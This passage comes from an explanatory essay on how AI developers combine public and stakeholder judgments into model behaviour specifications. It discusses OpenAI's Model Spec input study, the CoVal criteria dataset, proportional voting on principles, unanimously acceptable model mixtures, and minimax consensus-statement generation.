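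To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI asked a reasoning model to rank the same responses according to the document. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

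An average of 80% gives little information about the least satisfied participants. Each participant might agree with the ranker 80% of the time, or nine tenths of them might agree 85% of the time and the rest only 35%. The minimax rule would treat these cases very differently.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the gaps into amendments:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the text, and used the ranker to select those that brought it closer to the participants' rankings.
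- In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them.

The automated version resembles the sum rule. If agreement means the share of response pairs that a participant and the ranker order the same way, raising average agreement is the same as lowering the total distance between rankings. But the method compares only the amendments that the model proposed, and its results depend on how the ranker interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a different base model could change the results.

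The researcher sometimes noticed things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's version would be hard to extend to many more people, and OpenAI doesn't describe a formula the researcher used to weigh one participant's explanation against another's.

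The project focused on preferences that participants broadly shared, so views held by only a few had little chance of changing the text. OpenAI says that disagreements among participants reveal value trade-offs and cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. It leaves these disagreements to future research, although they are where a developer most needs a merging rule.

### Criteria written by the crowd

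In January 2026, OpenAI researchers followed up with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of criteria for judging responses. The same participants each ranked the responses to a prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

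The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. A response's score is the sum of the contributions from the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable score. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, and one that a single person writes and rates 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. Adding up the ratings would have given 80 and 10. The formula therefore gives a lone participant much more influence than a sum would, and a good reason to exaggerate their ratings.

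The core version is closer to a specification, because it keeps only compatible criteria, usually four per prompt. A language model and human reviewers merged similar criteria and selected those with the highest average ratings. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half −10, its average is 0, the same as a criterion nobody cares about, so the most divisive criteria tend to disappear.

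One prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that didn't scold the user. The core version includes neither, so it leaves out the disputed question, as the Polis score does. Under this version, the assistant should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only advertising.

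Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. They tested both versions on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Participants preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core version 76%.

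So discarding most of the criteria seems to have done no harm. But Hitzig and colleagues combined the crowd's rankings by averaging each response's position, which is the Borda rule. A minority's preferences have little effect on such an average, so the test can't show whether the core version represents those preferences. The researchers present the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and stress that the criteria express the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

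### What the drafters still decide

No major developer appears to have published a sum rule or a minimax rule for merging judgments into its specification. The Polis score is the closest to a formal rule, and Huang and colleagues used it for an experimental model. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI's account contains no formula for combining their opinions or the public's.

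Both companies' staff kept a lot of discretion. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's staff had to choose a cutoff for the scores and turn short public statements into principles suitable for training. OpenAI chose the prompts and responses, which determined what people could disagree about. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Public input was also less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, so it had the most effect on defaults that users can already change themselves.

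There are good reasons for some of this discretion. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation and whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent. Participants couldn't judge either of these by looking at one conversation at a time. They also judged each principle without weighing it against others, for example rating erotic content without considering children's safety. A formal rule applied to their answers would have left out the same considerations.

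The disadvantage of OpenAI's internal review is that outsiders can't check the result. If the company had used a published formula instead, anyone could rerun it on the data OpenAI released and see which participants lost. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

AI models still have discretion in how they apply a finished specification. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares them to judges, who have to choose between plausible readings of a rule when a new case arises. Even a specification with the smallest possible total distance from the raters' judgments could therefore produce behaviour that few of the raters expected.

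### Voting on thresholds and principles

Bachmann and colleagues propose replacing some of this discretion with voting rules. They use "stakeholders" to mean everyone an AI system affects, including the general public, and identify the stages of development at which stakeholders could make decisions.

Bachmann and colleagues propose that, before development begins, stakeholders agree on tests that the finished system must pass. A company might be allowed to use AI to screen job applications, for example, only if the system's measured bias is below a set limit. To reduce the influence of outliers and strategic voters, they suggest setting these limits with procedures based on the median, which minimises the sum of distances for numerical judgments.

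They suggest choosing a constitution's principles by multi-winner voting, as in a committee election. Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles, 60 people approve one list of ten, and 40 approve a completely different list of ten. If the ten principles with the most approvals win, all of them come from the first list. A proportional rule would take six from the first list and four from the second.

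A proportional rule would protect a large minority much better than an average does. But multi-winner voting normally assumes that any ten candidates can serve together. If the first list lets the assistant swear on request and the second says it must never swear, a proportional rule could elect both principles. The developer would have to add constraints on which principles can be chosen together, and then there might be no exactly proportional result.

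They also propose measuring how existing systems treat stakeholders. To test for participation, a developer would run the system with and without one stakeholder's stated preferences and count how often taking part made the outcome worse for that person. (The inequality they print for this property is reversed, but their description in words is correct.) Another measure, of fairness over time, checks whether a group that makes up 10% of stakeholders can influence at least 10% of decisions over a long series. This would suit a document that changes as often as the Model Spec. A developer could record who lost each disputed clause and give those people more weight in later revisions. The tenth rater might then win a clause every few revisions, without the nine giving up half of their clauses at once.

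The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and leaves open how to choose the measures and their limits together in a way that is fair to everyone. A team led by Markus Brill, which includes Boehmer, is working on a similar problem with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The team plans to develop methods for merging people's safety conditions and the levels of risk they would accept, as a contribution to a "gatekeeper AI" that would reduce the risks from AI agents. Such a gatekeeper would need both clauses and numerical limits, so the team can't rely on a method that works for only one of them.

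### A mixture that everyone accepts

Before releasing a model, a company may need its lawyers, safety team and outside experts to all approve it. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how to find a choice they all accept. They let the developer mix options, for instance by sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer one.

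In their example, three stakeholders value three options on a scale from 0 to 1, and each has a minimum below which they reject a proposal:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders. A mixture of the options uses option 1 for 25% of traffic, option 2 for 60% and option 3 for 15%. It gives stakeholder 1 a value of 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64, which is above that stakeholder's minimum, and it also exceeds the minimums of the other two stakeholders.

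A rule that maximised total value would choose option 2, which totals 1.8 against 1.685 for the mixture, but stakeholder 3 would block it. A rule that maximised the lowest value couldn't choose among the three options, because the lowest value in each is 0.2. Choo and colleagues' method is closest to a cap on losses that each person sets for themselves. It accepts any mixture that meets every minimum and doesn't try to improve on it for anyone.

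The stakeholders don't have to state the numbers in the table. They only accept or reject the proposals that they see. Stakeholder 1 accepts options 1 and 2 and rejects option 3. The developer then proposes mixtures of options 1 and 3, halving the range each time, and finds that stakeholder 1 accepts them once option 1 has at least half the traffic. In mixtures of options 2 and 3, stakeholder 1 accepts only when option 2 has all of it. From these two turning points, the developer can work out that stakeholder 1 accepts a mixture exactly when

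2 × (share of option 1) + (share of option 2) ≥ 1

For the mixture in the table, this is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

Choo and colleagues prove that a developer can often avoid learning everyone's limits in this detail. In their basic algorithm, the developer proposes a mixture, learns the limits of someone who rejects it, and proposes another that respects all the limits found so far. But the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

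Sometimes no mixture satisfies every stakeholder. If two stakeholders each want a different option at least 60% of the time, the shares would have to add up to 120%. The algorithm then reports that no acceptable mixture exists, and the developer should look for new options, such as a version with extra safeguards.

Minority views have complete protection here, since one stakeholder can block a mixture that a thousand others accept. This power also gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate their minimums. In the example, stakeholder 3 could claim a minimum of 0.38 instead of 0.3 and get a mixture worth at least that much. If they claimed 0.39, no mixture would satisfy everyone.

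The method also assumes that people judge a mixture by its average, which is reasonable for a rate of errors but less so for clauses. With nine raters against one, the developer could apply 1111 in half of conversations and 0000 in the rest. Everyone would then lose two clauses on average, as under the minimax rule, but a user might get drug harm-reduction advice one day and a refusal the next. A rater who thinks the assistant should never help anyone make a bomb would not accept a mixture in which it helps 1% of the time.

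### Statements for the least satisfied participant

A developer could ask a language model to write a text that suits everyone, instead of choosing between existing clauses. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, writes several candidate statements from people's opinions and uses a voting procedure to choose among them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this makes only the choice fair, while the language model still determines the candidates. They try to protect the least satisfied participant as the model writes.

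They represent each participant by a language model that has that person's written opinion in its prompt. They assume that the more likely this model is to write a statement, the better the statement suits the participant. They measure this likelihood by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model would be choosing between, so a lower number means a better fit. A statement's score is its perplexity for the participant it fits worst. Minimising this score is the minimax rule, with perplexity as the distance.

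Their most successful search method in the first test, beam search, builds a statement a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it extends the four best partial statements in several ways, scores each extension by its fit for the worst-off participant, and keeps the best four. Another method, lookahead, tries out short continuations before choosing each word. The researchers compared both with simply writing several complete drafts and picking the one with the best score. The first test used the model Llama 3.1 8B and three questions, including whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. The second used Gemma 2 9B and five questions, and GPT-4.1 also ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant:

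| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off participant, first test | Same measure, second test | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 (1 is best, 6 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 or 5 drafts | 6.35 | 9.75 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | not tested | 7.43 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, same model | 9.67 | 17.11 | 5.40 |

Beam search did best in the first test, partly because it optimised the same measure that the researchers used to score it. In the second test, the best of 50 drafts had a slightly lower perplexity than beam search's output and a much better rank from GPT-4.1. The evidence therefore supports choosing among drafts to suit the least satisfied participant more strongly than it supports word-by-word beam search.

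No participant rated any of these statements, but Blair and Larson checked their measure on older data, in which 42 people had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements about it. Statements to which the model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher ratings, though the correlation was somewhat low. It rose when the model's input included more of the person's writing.

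Protecting the least satisfied participant can also produce vague text. In a larger test, the researchers used 41 people's opinions on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county. The beam-search statement, which scored 3.29, was a call for affordable housing, better transport and mental-health services, and a community that welcomes everyone. The Habermas Machine procedure produced more specific proposals, such as traffic cameras and protection for tenants' rights, and scored 14.08. In a behaviour specification, a clause requiring the assistant to treat questions about drugs with care and respect might score very well, because people on both sides could have written it, but it would leave open whether the assistant should give the advice.

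Blair and Larson recommend treating the statements their method generates as material for discussion, not as binding decisions. A developer could follow this advice by using the method to draft clauses and then asking participants to accept or reject each one.
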